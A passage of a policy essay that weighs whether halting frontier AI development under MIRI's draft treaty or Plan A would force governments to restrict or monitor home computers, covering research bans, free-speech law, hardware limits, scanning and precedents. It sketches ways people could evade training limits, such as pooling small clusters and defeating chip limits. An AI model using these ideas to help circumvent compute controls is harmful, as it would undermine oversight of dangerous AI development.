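All these dates count from the point when a limit of 16 H100-equivalents is only just low enough, and MIRI's limits leave some margin. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with 10²² FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval, have so far appeared innocuous. A top gaming card would take 96 years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and 9,600 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

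Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, would let people keep using existing AI systems because "these systems are not catastrophically dangerous." If that is right, even training runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP have not been enough to produce a catastrophically dangerous system with the methods used so far. A projection would then start at least a hundred times above the draft's ban threshold, which adds about four years at the threefold rate.

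Plan A estimated that one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If the world has five billion such devices, 5 percent is 250 million. If the number needed fell threefold each year, the same job would fit on one average device in nearly 18 years. This is consistent with the 3.5 years above, because that calculation begins with 16 data-center chips and ends with a good gaming card, while this one begins with a leading model and ends with something like a phone.

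People could pool their machines long before any single one could reach a training limit alone. The record decentralized training run that Alexander mentions was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, or around 10²³ FLOP if a leading model takes 10²⁶. That is ten times the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval and a tenth of the amount it bans. Because the run used AI chips, it is better evidence of what owners of small clusters could do than of what gamers could.

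Barnett regards training across many small clusters, each within the permitted size, as one of the main ways to get around a halt, and notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for it. By the formula, ten top gaming cards working together without loss would have a capacity of 3.3 H100-equivalents, which the limit would reach in 1.4 years at the threefold rate. Real cards on home internet connections would lose much of that capacity. Barnett suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to block such projects, and that if it weren't, governments could lower the permitted size, though this would require more intrusive tracking.

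### The missing number

When a training limit could reach personal computers depends heavily on how much computation it would take to train a dangerous AI, and no projection can supply that figure. The table gives the number of years until one top gaming card could train such an AI in about a year, under three guesses at the computation needed with today's methods. It leaves out improvements in chips.

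| Computation a dangerous AI would take today | Threefold yearly fall | Twofold | 1.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 7 years | 25 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 13 years | 51 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 13 years | 20 years | 76 years |

Better measurements of algorithmic progress would help to choose a column in the table. Choosing a row is harder, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Training computation may also be the wrong thing to count. Developers already get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Scher and colleagues think that approaches to AI other than today's neural networks would probably need far less computation. If one of them succeeded, the limit could fail without first passing through the stages in the table.

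Neither side can therefore rely on a particular date. Critics who say that a halt must reach home computers within a few years are assuming that dangerous AI is only slightly beyond what 16 H100s can train and that research will continue to move fast. Advocates who expect it to take decades have to assume that progress will be slow or that dangerous AI takes far more computing power to train. If the halt is to last as long as MIRI would like, they may have to assume both.

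Barnett concludes that governments may recognize a point of no return only after they have passed it, and recommends acting early. That is reasonable advice about when to start tracking chips in data centers, given how little is known, but applying the same caution to the size of the training limit could bring home computers under control too early.

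## Whether banning research can postpone the endpoint, and its cost to liberty

MIRI's main reply to the objection is that governments should stop the research that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues concede that home computers would otherwise become dangerous and that monitoring them would be wrong. If governments stopped the research, the limit on clusters would not have to fall, and nobody would have to decide what to do about home computers.

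They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but present this ban as necessary. AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so a halt that limited only computation would let the algorithms keep improving. MIRI's May 2026 summary gives the same reason for restricting research and describes the training thresholds as designed to exclude "most household and personal use." Scher and colleagues made the case again in a July conference paper.

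The ban would have to last as long as the halt, which could be decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had, among other things, several years of success at alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The ban therefore needs to delay cheap training only until then, but nobody knows how long that would take.

### What researchers could no longer do

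The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs;
- methods of training across scattered machines that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that evade the training limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips or their components;
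- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and banned work, which they must prevent. Member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. That clause binds governments, but Scher and colleagues explain that it makes each state responsible for preventing these activities on its territory, so it would also restrict private lecturers and bloggers.

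An earlier version of the research clause, Article VIII of the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, was broader. It restricts research into training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware," which is the work that would bring the endpoint closer. It also restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The later text drops both phrases, though the technical body could restore them by redefining restricted research. Scher and colleagues give research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as an example of what the body might add. Restricting that research would affect companies that design gaming cards.

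The clause is also poorly suited to its purpose. Scher and colleagues worry first about the steady yearly fall in the computation needed for training, which can come entirely from small improvements. About ten a year, each saving a tenth of the computation, would produce a threefold fall. Their commentary says the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which goes much further than the clause. Applying the clause literally would let much of the trend continue, while following the commentary would require a government to police a large part of ordinary machine-learning work.

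### Enforcement against people

Each member country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, tells them where the boundaries lie and punishes those who cross them. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they invite governments to consider whether a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense commits a crime against humanity. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting restricted methods discovered by accident, so that it could keep them from spreading.

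Governments would also have to convince each other that they were enforcing the ban. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on neighboring ones, and the interviewee's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The technical body could track where these people worked and place auditors inside risky organizations, such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum if they needed it. Scher and colleagues also consider paying them, but note that this might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

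Scher (2025) addressed whether AI researchers would lose their freedom of movement in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft. Scher replied that the United States already tries hard to stop its intelligence and military staff from defecting, and that governments could apply similar methods to people with critical knowledge of AI. The published draft contains no travel ban.

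How many people this would touch depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Group | Number of people | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the industry; one Amazon research head put it below 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors listed for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
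| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of one model-sharing site, 4.8 million students of one online course |

The numbers are rough, and in the talk Scher had put the technical staff of top companies at 1,000 or 2,000. But they show why a ban on chip research would be easier to enforce than one on software research. Small groups can't build their own chip factories, so inspectors could watch a few companies and leave their employees alone. Software research has no such bottleneck. Scher and colleagues think governments could follow a significant fraction of the top researchers, which might mean interviews and employment checks for several thousand people. Governments would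 be tracking them because of what they know, and most of them would have done nothing wrong.

### What earlier secrecy achieved

MIRI's main precedent is the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, unless officials decide to release it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study co-written by the treaty's lead author, notes that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of anyone else having them. It cautiously credits secrecy with some of this, but adds that most of the basic science was public before the war and that a weapon required infrastructure. Uranium plants are hard to build and hide, so the nuclear record cannot show how much secrecy achieves alone. At the endpoint, secrecy would have to work alone,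 since everyone would already own the equipment.

The best example of secrecy working by itself predates the law. In 1940, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Withholding the result may have changed the course of the German program, but it would have achieved nothing if the Germans had measured correctly. A halt that relied on secrecy alone would need every capable outsider to make such mistakes for decades.

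MIRI also cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets US agencies forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography. These orders affect inventors who apply for patents, so they don't stop a programmer who simply posts code online. Cryptography is the closest parallel to AI methods, because it is software that runs on ordinary machines. Scher and colleagues write that export rules held back its private development until 1996. Nearly every phone now uses strong encryption, so the rules delayed the technology but did not keep it out of private hands.

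The third precedent is a voluntary agreement. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. The guidelines ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. A similar agreement among AI researchers would do more than policing could, because people rarely do in secret what they think nobody should do. But the researchers would have to share a fear of what AI could do. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

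Scher adds a case from 2014, when the US government paused its funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The pause stopped only the government's money, Scher says, though people often remember it as a ban on the research. Cutting off funds would hurt AI laboratories that depend on grants, but it would do little to hinder someone with a salary from another job and a gaming PC.

### A few people with ordinary computers

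Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large secret projects, but they concede that smaller efforts, especially on approaches other than today's neural networks, might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Scher called the methods for checking compliance with the research ban a "kitchen sink approach" and wasn't sure they would work.

The ban could still slow progress a great deal without catching such people. Scher and colleagues observe that most researchers want legal, paid careers, and few would stay in a field with no jobs, conferences or journals. Those who continued in secret would no longer have new published results to build on. The limit on large training runs would also slow them if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many inventions help only at scale. Even a partial slowdown would be worth having. If the yearly fall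 in computation slowed from threefold to 1.2-fold, the earlier projection implies that the limit would fall to the level of a top gaming card in 21 years instead of 3.5.

However, some useful research needs little equipment. Patel and Han's experiments were small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, and better text accounted for most of the progress they found. A person who filters text at home uses no suspicious hardware and may look like any other programmer. Inspectors who watch data centers and former laboratory staff would not find out unless someone told them.

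The ban also could not remove what people already know. AI companies have unpublished methods, and some would probably leak during a long halt. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, warns that a defector could gain a big advantage almost at once by applying every banned software technique. In a comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that a secret project would struggle to stay hidden and would have at most a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The reply is reasonable for a government or company that cheats. It doesn't cover home users, who have far less computing power still but are much harder to find. If governments adopted MIRI's draft soon, it would stop discovery earlier than Plan A and so leave fewer techniques to leak.

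Delay would also make the ban harder to enforce. Scher counted researchers on the assumption that people do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using an AI to improve AI, which Scher, in August 2025, called a much harder problem. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. If a downloadable model running on a private machine could reduce the computing power needed for training, governments could enforce the research ban only by checking what people do on those machines. That would bring in the monitoring the ban was meant to avoid, possibly before any home computer could train a dangerous AI.

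A research ban begun early could plausibly postpone the endpoint by years. The precedents give little reason to expect decades, because much of the success of nuclear control came from the scarcity of materials, and control of cryptography, which depended on nothing scarce, eventually failed.

### Publishing and the First Amendment

In American law, an order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from printing classified Defense Department research. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. They conclude that classifying AI research and enforcing the classification would be a classic prior restraint and would have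 to pass this test.

A court has directly examined the born-secret rule only once. In 1979 a magazine, The Progressive, planned to print an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It." The government sued, and a federal district judge forbade publication, reasoning that free speech did not extend to information destructive enough to end both speech and life. Then a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on it.

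An American judge has barred a magazine from publishing an article because the danger seemed grave enough, but the decision binds no other court, and the order soon became pointless once the information was published elsewhere. That information didn't give anyone a bomb, since a reader would still have needed plutonium. A recipe for training a dangerous AI on a gaming PC would be different, because publishing it once, in one country, could defeat the ban everywhere.

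Mark and Scher doubt that the 1979 reasoning would carry over to AI. The government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, but nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. The government's case is even harder when progress comes from many small improvements, because a court applies the test to the individual publication. A paper that saves a tenth of the computation matters only as one of dozens and does no direct or immediate damage by itself.

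A license for training or releasing a model would stand a better chance in court. Courts accept licensing schemes that affect speech if officials apply clear standards and decide promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that those organizations were about to attack the United States. They think judges could similarly accept future harm from a released model as a reason to restrict it. This is awkward for MIRI because the limits on training runs are easier to defend in court than the limits on research, which are supposed to keep home computers out of the treaty.

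Mark and Scher reach a similar result for computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to publish an encryption program he had written, and won on the ground that programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The government backed down before the Supreme Court could hear the case, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not the finished weights. The ban would apply to the algorithms. MIRI presented an earlier version, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise, and other lawyers may disagree. But these doubts are more credible because Scher had an incentive to find the ban lawful.

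In the talk, Scher defended research bans by pointing out that the FBI shows up if you try to build a bomb. The comparison suits an illegal training run, which is an act. But the research clause would also forbid people to explain a method to others, which free societies have usually been slower to punish. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in 1971 that the First Amendment protects only political speech, not scientific speech, which would remove the difficulty. American courts have rejected that view and protect academic work.

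Howard Morland, who wrote the Progressive article, raised a problem that Bork's view doesn't solve. He complained in a 2005 law-review article that the born-secret rule covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, and so denies free-speech protection to discussion of the one public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. A halt could create a similar problem. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test new models to decide whether the training limits should change, and would keep the details of the tests secret by default. Officials who wanted to lower the limit toward home computers could cite results that no outsider could check, while the research ban stopped independent scientists from running comparable experiments.

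For most people, who own a computer and do no AI research, the ban would be much less intrusive than monitoring. Several thousand researchers would lose much of their privacy and perhaps their careers, and far more people would lose some freedom to publish and teach. Someone who objects mainly to the state inspecting private machines could accept that tradeoff, although it limits a freedom that American courts protect especially strongly. The tradeoff is worse if research eventually gets past the ban, because governments would then have to decide whether to monitor home computers anyway, with the tracking of researchers and the secrecy already in place.

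## What monitoring a personal computer would involve

If a research ban failed, a government enforcing a halt would have to decide what to do about home machines. The critics' third premise is that the government could do nothing effective without closely watching the owners. Whether that is true depends on the method. Methods range from chips that cannot do the forbidden work, which send no information to anyone, to officials searching houses.

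Engineers have designed most monitoring tools for data centers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons why governments could check how developers use computing power: it is measurable, and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. The second reason does not apply to home computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of 35 measures that a halt might use. Monitoring in data centers got the top grade. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers got the lowest, meaning that no working prototype exists. They hoped to leave consumer machines alone unless dangerous models had already spread or dangerous training needed very little computation.

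Even the tools for monitoring data centers are unfinished. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to switch data centers off and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. So nobody can yet show that mild enforcement on home computers would work, or say exactly how intrusive effective enforcement would be.

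The table lists the main options from least to most revealing, with the grades from Barnett and colleagues where they gave one.

| Measure | What the authority learns | Readiness | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that cannot train large models | Nothing | Medium, for chips that only run models | Most training, including small legal projects |
| Cap on linked chips | Nothing, or which chips connect to which | Low, if the chip enforces it | Pooling machines with other people |
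| Register of purchases | Who owns which chip | High, for AI chips | Anonymous purchase and easy resale |
| Power and network readings | When a machine works hard, and when people are home | Meters exist; recognizing training in homes is unproven | Privacy of daily routine |
| Reports from software or the chip | Anything from one yes-or-no answer to a log of every program | Low | The final say over the machine |
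| Inspection of homes | Everything on the machine and in the room | Police already do it, case by case | Privacy of the home |

### Limits built into the hardware

Plan A's fallback for a boom in consumer hardware is a chip that runs games and office software but cannot train AI. If manufacturers could make such a chip, the third premise would be false.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over whether such a chip is possible. Graphics and AI training both consist largely of multiplying and adding big grids of numbers, and one reader couldn't see how a chip would refuse that work only when it served AI. Others replied, without giving measurements, that AI chips handle much larger grids at once, and that a training run on ordinary graphics cards would cost about ten times as much. Even if that figure is right, a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training would offset the extra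 cost in about two years.

Limiting memory might work better than limiting speed. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the chip has to store intermediate results as well as the weights. But games and video editing also need memory, so the limit would affect people with no interest in AI.

NVIDIA tried a narrower restriction in 2021, when it halved the speed at which some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card, and by the middle of 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on others. A better-designed limit might last longer, since miners had a strong financial motive to defeat this one and NVIDIA was protecting its supply of cards for gamers rather than public safety. But it would have to recognize a much more varied activity than mining one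 currency.

A redesign would apply only to new machines. Cards people already owned would keep their abilities for as long as they worked, so governments would have to order the change years before the endpoint, without knowing when it would come. If they ordered it late, they would have to buy back old cards or track them.

Another option is to let a chip work normally but limit how many others it can connect to. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes AI chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. The updates that chips exchange during training can be as large as the model itself. For a model of ten billion weights, stored at one byte each, sending an update takes about three seconds over the 25-gigabit connection in MIRI's draft and about 13 minutes over a home connection with 100-megabit upload.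 Newer methods send smaller updates less often, but slow connections still limit pooled training.

Aguirre writes that AI chips already contain the hardware for a first version of these controls, whereas Barnett and colleagues gave chip-based enforcement a low grade in the same year. A cap on links might delay when hobbyists could train a dangerous model together, but it can't prevent such training once one machine is enough. Aguirre says his limits would need no intrusive surveillance because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, though he concedes that the limits would eventually cover even individual GPUs as hardware gets faster.

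### Registers and meters

Officials could use a register of purchases to see who owned a powerful graphics card, but not what the owner did with it. Governments know how to run such a register. Since January 2026 the United States has required makers of AI chips to verify their customers' identities much as banks do, according to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. He compares Plan A's chip rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which he says have not led to dystopia. Under the medicine rules, factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A register of gaming cards would most resemble that database. It would add tens of millions of buyers a year, and it would soon be out of date unless owners also reported every resale.

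Chips could help keep the register accurate by proving roughly where they are. Aguirre describes how a station would send a chip a message and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. Using several stations could narrow the area enough to show whether a chip had left the country, but not enough to identify the house. Barnett and colleagues grade hardware-based location tracking low.

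Electricity use reveals more about a household than about its computer. A gaming PC at full load draws roughly half a kilowatt, so a machine that trained a model day and night would use about 12 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as a small electric heater uses in eight hours. A utility might notice the constant load, but it could come from cryptocurrency mining, a home server or a greenhouse lamp. The same readings would show when the household got up, went out and went to bed. Inspectors at a data center have an easier task, because they already know what equipment the building contains.

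Network traffic has a similar weakness as a signal. People who pool their machines send large, steady uploads. An internet provider could see these but could not easily tell them from backups if they were encrypted. Someone who downloads a collection of text and trains alone, which is the case that defines the endpoint, sends almost nothing.

### Reports from inside the machine

To learn whether a computer was training a model, an authority would need information from the computer itself. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a second processor, placed beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, that would check everything passing in and out. It could count the operations in a training run and stop the run at a limit unless the user had a license. It could also prove to an auditor that the user had stayed below the limit, without disclosing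 the model or the data. The proposal is a research program for AI chips, and they wanted about $30 million and three years for it before industry could take over.

Such a device could reveal very little if it were installed in a home computer, perhaps only whether the machine had passed 10²² FLOP. But the usefulness of such a simple counter would depend on the limit. A top gaming card takes about a year to perform 10²² operations at full speed, so a person who plays for two and a half hours a day would take almost ten years. At 10²¹, the same person would pass the limit in about a year. The counter would then have to distinguish games from training, perhaps by counting only the kinds of operation that AI uses most, although games now use some of those to sharpen images. It would also have to detect whether ten small runs were parts of one large run. A lower limit would therefore require the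 device to examine the owner's activity more closely.

Ammann and Dalrymple want the rules in the second processor to be updatable after sale, to adapt to new policies and threats. Tampering would erase its secrets and disable the chip. A company that buys AI chips for a data center can accept this as a condition of business, but a person's home computer could lose an ability overnight, or stop working altogether if the tamper detector mistook a repair for an attack. Aguirre's version would license computation in small amounts, so whoever issued the licenses could cut off a user by withholding the next one. By default the chip's seller would issue them, though he suggests that several parties could have to agree.

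Monitoring software would be cheaper because it could run on existing computers, but Barnett and colleagues note that it may be easier to subvert than other methods. It would also have to read some of what is on the machine. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined that problem in a different setting, client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer searches the owner's files for illegal material and reports what it finds. The fourteen researchers, who included some of the inventors of modern encryption, concluded that people could evade the scanner, an innocent person's enemies could provoke false reports about them, and hackers would gain a new way into the device. They also warned that an agency could easily extend a scanner to new targets, and that owners would have trouble finding out because the list of targets is secret.

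Apple had announced such a system that August. It would compare photos that users uploaded to Apple's cloud service with known images of child abuse. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching software from Apple's operating system and made unrelated pictures that the software treated as identical. Apple said this was not the final version, and it dropped the plan in 2022.

A scanner for AI training would have a harder job than Apple's, because anyone can write new training code and there is no list of known files to match. It could be less intrusive in one respect, since training takes weeks of heavy computation. The software could ignore photos and messages and check only programs that had kept the graphics card busy for days, though the computer's owner would have to trust that it ignored everything else.

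### Hardware that overrules its owner

Some people object to these controls even if the controls report nothing. One reader of Astral Codex Ten already avoids graphics cards with mining limits, runs Linux, and bought a phone that lets its owner change the software. Another would rather go back to the slower machines of ten or twenty years ago than have functions deliberately removed from a new one. On this view, capping the speed of everyone's computer would be less offensive than blocking fast computers from doing certain work.

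Aguirre points out that most modern phones already run only approved operating systems and that their makers can lock them remotely. This shows that the technology exists, but a phone company locks a stolen phone for its owner's benefit, whereas a training limit would act against what the owner wants. People who dislike locked phones can also buy a different kind, as the first reader did. A training limit would be useless if people could legally buy unlocked computers, so the law would have to ban them.

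The first reader suggested, as a compromise, controlling only hardware too powerful to run at home and raising the limit as technology improved. This wouldn't work for a halt if training kept needing less computing power, because the limit would have to fall. Another reader replied that very few people would lose anything they cared about, and that hobbies should not count for much against a danger to the species. That reply is strong if the danger is real and the restriction would prevent it, but weaker if determined people could get round the restriction while everyone else had to live with it.

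### False alarms and home inspections

Any check that reports suspected training would sometimes be wrong, and small error rates matter a great deal when a government checks everyone. Suppose it checked a billion computers once, and the check wrongly flagged one innocent machine in 10,000, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. It would flag 100,000 innocent owners. Suppose also that 100 people really were training forbidden models and that the check caught 90 of them. Then

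share of flagged owners who are guilty = 90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09 percent

or about one in 1,100. These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem would remain with any realistic ones, because offenders would be so rare. For half of the flagged owners to be guilty, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11 million. If the government ran the check every month and the errors fell on different people each time, it would flag about 1.2 million innocent owners a year.

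If a register of purchases showed that only ten million of the computers had a card powerful enough to matter, officials could check those alone and flag about 1,000 innocent owners. A second check that cleared 99 percent of those owners would leave ten, but this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. A student who trains small, legal models, or an animator whose computer renders film scenes all night, would probably trigger both. Still, a government that kept a little information on every buyer could avoid investigating many of them.

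Someone would have to examine the remaining machines. Police have long searched computers, and a search can reveal the owner's letters, photos and medical records along with any forbidden model. Investigators would have to search 100,000 computers to clear everyone in the first example. If they searched only a few, most people who had trained a dangerous model would escape detection. A chip that blocked training would avoid these searches, but it would sometimes block legal work by mistake.

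Monitoring of computers might begin before the endpoint. Barnett and colleagues list monitoring "the computers and research activities of AI researchers" among the ways to enforce a ban on research. They grade it medium, above any of their measures for monitoring consumer machines. They don't say whether this means only work computers, but a government worried about secret research would have reason to include home computers too.

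### Private AI use in monitored data centers

A plan could also expose a great deal of private life even if it left every home computer alone. People can ask an open-weight model anything on their own machines without anyone else knowing, but a company's AI requires them to send each question to a data center. Plan A would stop the training of new open-weight models after 2030, so people who wanted a more capable AI than the open-weight models already released would have to use a data center.

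Alexander argues the ban needs no surveillance, because companies would stop making the models and nobody would search computers for existing ones. He also doubts the ban would take much away. The newest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and if a model in 2030 cost $10 billion, few companies would give it away. Plan A would instead require companies to publish their research, so that many firms in several countries could build comparable AIs. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without this requirement.

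*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published in July 2026, concentrates on what would happen inside the data centers. Under Plan A, governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic as plain text. The critic expects nearly all business, engineering and politics to depend on AI by then, so access to AI traffic would amount to access to almost everything. The plan promises zero data retention for consumers, but the critic reports that it sets three worldwide caps:

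- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer AI with zero data retention;
- 100 million for AI with a probabilistic version of that promise;
- 100 billion for AI with no such promise.

The fully private share would be about one millionth of the total. If a billion people used it, each H100 would serve 10,000 of them, enough only for fairly weak AI. The critic also finds no mechanism to enforce the privacy promise. The plan has elaborate arrangements to keep the United States and China from abandoning the limits on AI, but either government could drop zero data retention while the rest of the deal continued.

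Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown. He said Plan A would make abuse harder because it would have more leading AI companies, in more countries, and would let the public see how they train their models. He accepted that governments might start with Plan A and move to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether the same wasn't true of the other plans. He also said the plan would still work acceptably without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. This is a significant concession because it makes the most contested restriction optional. However, in the same discussion, one of the plan's authors agreed that freely available models would probably lead to engineered pandemics eventually, and hoped that defenses would be strong enough by then.

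Another participant questioned whether Plan A would change much, since the US government can already, in theory, obtain conversations with commercial chatbots, and few people run models at home. Companies also monitor these conversations. Alexander cites a case in which about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who months later killed eight people in Canada. But a different commenter pointed out that the government now has to give a company a reason for demanding records, or lie about the reason, while a tap would let it read them without asking anyone.

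The critic also answered the point that few people run open-weight models at home. Other people benefit from them too, because a medium-sized company can put the models on its own servers and small providers can sell private access to them. The critic also argued that private use creates "herd immunity," as defenders of strong encryption do. If a reasonable share of the public uses private tools, the government can't treat using them as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later comes under threat can switch to them. The participant who had raised the objection agreed that losing the models would be a real loss but was unsure how strong the herd immunity argument is when so few people use them. The argument does seem to require that a sizable minority use private tools.

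The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* describes the work of the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who argues that people under digital surveillance censor themselves even when nobody threatens or punishes them. If he is right, a tap could change what people ask an AI even if officials never read their messages.

Some of this exposure may be avoidable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which inspectors would not receive the traffic. The data center would keep its own records and hand over only cryptographic fingerprints of them, which prevent it from altering the records later. Inspectors could then pick a random sample to be checked in a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed form. Governments could confirm that a data center was not training a forbidden model and would learn almost nothing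 about its customers. The design also depends on physical monitoring of the equipment. That is practical in a few thousand buildings, but applying it to home computers would again put inspectors in people's houses.

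## What earlier controls and surveillance did

Critics of a halt predict that officials would use their powers over computers for other purposes and keep them after the need had passed. Governments have held comparable powers before, and Scott Alexander finds their record reassuring. In his July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall.

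### Medicines, cocaine and cold tablets

The rules for drugmakers and pharmacies add little to the price of Xanax, since a month's supply sells for $14. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks they burden doctors and patients more through extra forms, arguments with pharmacists, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But the rules hardly affect anyone else. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate than Xanax factories, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

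Alexander contrasts the rules on Xanax with the ban on cocaine, which brought no-knock raids and enriched cartels abroad. He presents these as two different kinds of regulation, but the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers both drugs, and having Xanax without a prescription is also a crime. The pharmacy rules can be mild partly because the police deal with people who get their pills elsewhere. Police raid homes over cocaine because many people want it and have no legal way to buy it.

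A rule on chip factories would resemble the pharmacy rules. A rule on what people do with a computer at home would be closer to a ban on possession. It would be easier to enforce than a drug ban in one way, because hardly anyone wants to train a superintelligence at home, so no cartel would form to supply them. It would be harder in another, because drug police look for something that few households own and that dogs can smell, whereas a forbidden training run would take place on a machine that people own for good reasons.

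Cold tablets are a better comparison than either drug. Many contain pseudoephedrine, which home cooks used to make methamphetamine. In 2006 Congress made shops keep the tablets behind the counter, check each buyer's identity, record the sale and refuse to sell anyone more than a set limit. Police found about 24,000 methamphetamine labs and related sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen again to about 15,000, because cooks sent groups of people to buy within the limit and learned a recipe for smaller batches.

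A register of gaming cards could fail in the same two ways, because buyers could split their purchases or use methods that need less hardware. It would probably not lead to raids on ordinary buyers, since the cold-tablet register did not, but it would produce some absurd cases. Under the tablet register, police in Indiana arrested a grandmother in 2009 who had bought two boxes of cold medicine for her family within a week.

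### Customer checks at banks

Alexander also argues that people who fear Plan A already accept heavier surveillance. He writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. When the US government extended such checks to buyers of AI chips, he noticed no protest from the people who foresee tyranny in Plan A. His complaint about consistency is fair, but the history of bank checks offers some support to both sides.

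The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, mainly to catch tax evaders and organized crime. Congress later extended the system to drug money. In the 1990s banks began to report customers who seemed suspicious, and the law forbids them to tell those customers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added terrorism to the system's purposes and required identity checks on new accounts. Casinos, money-transfer shops and cryptocurrency exchanges now have similar duties. In the 2023 fiscal year, American firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. Hundreds of law-enforcement agencies can search these reports.

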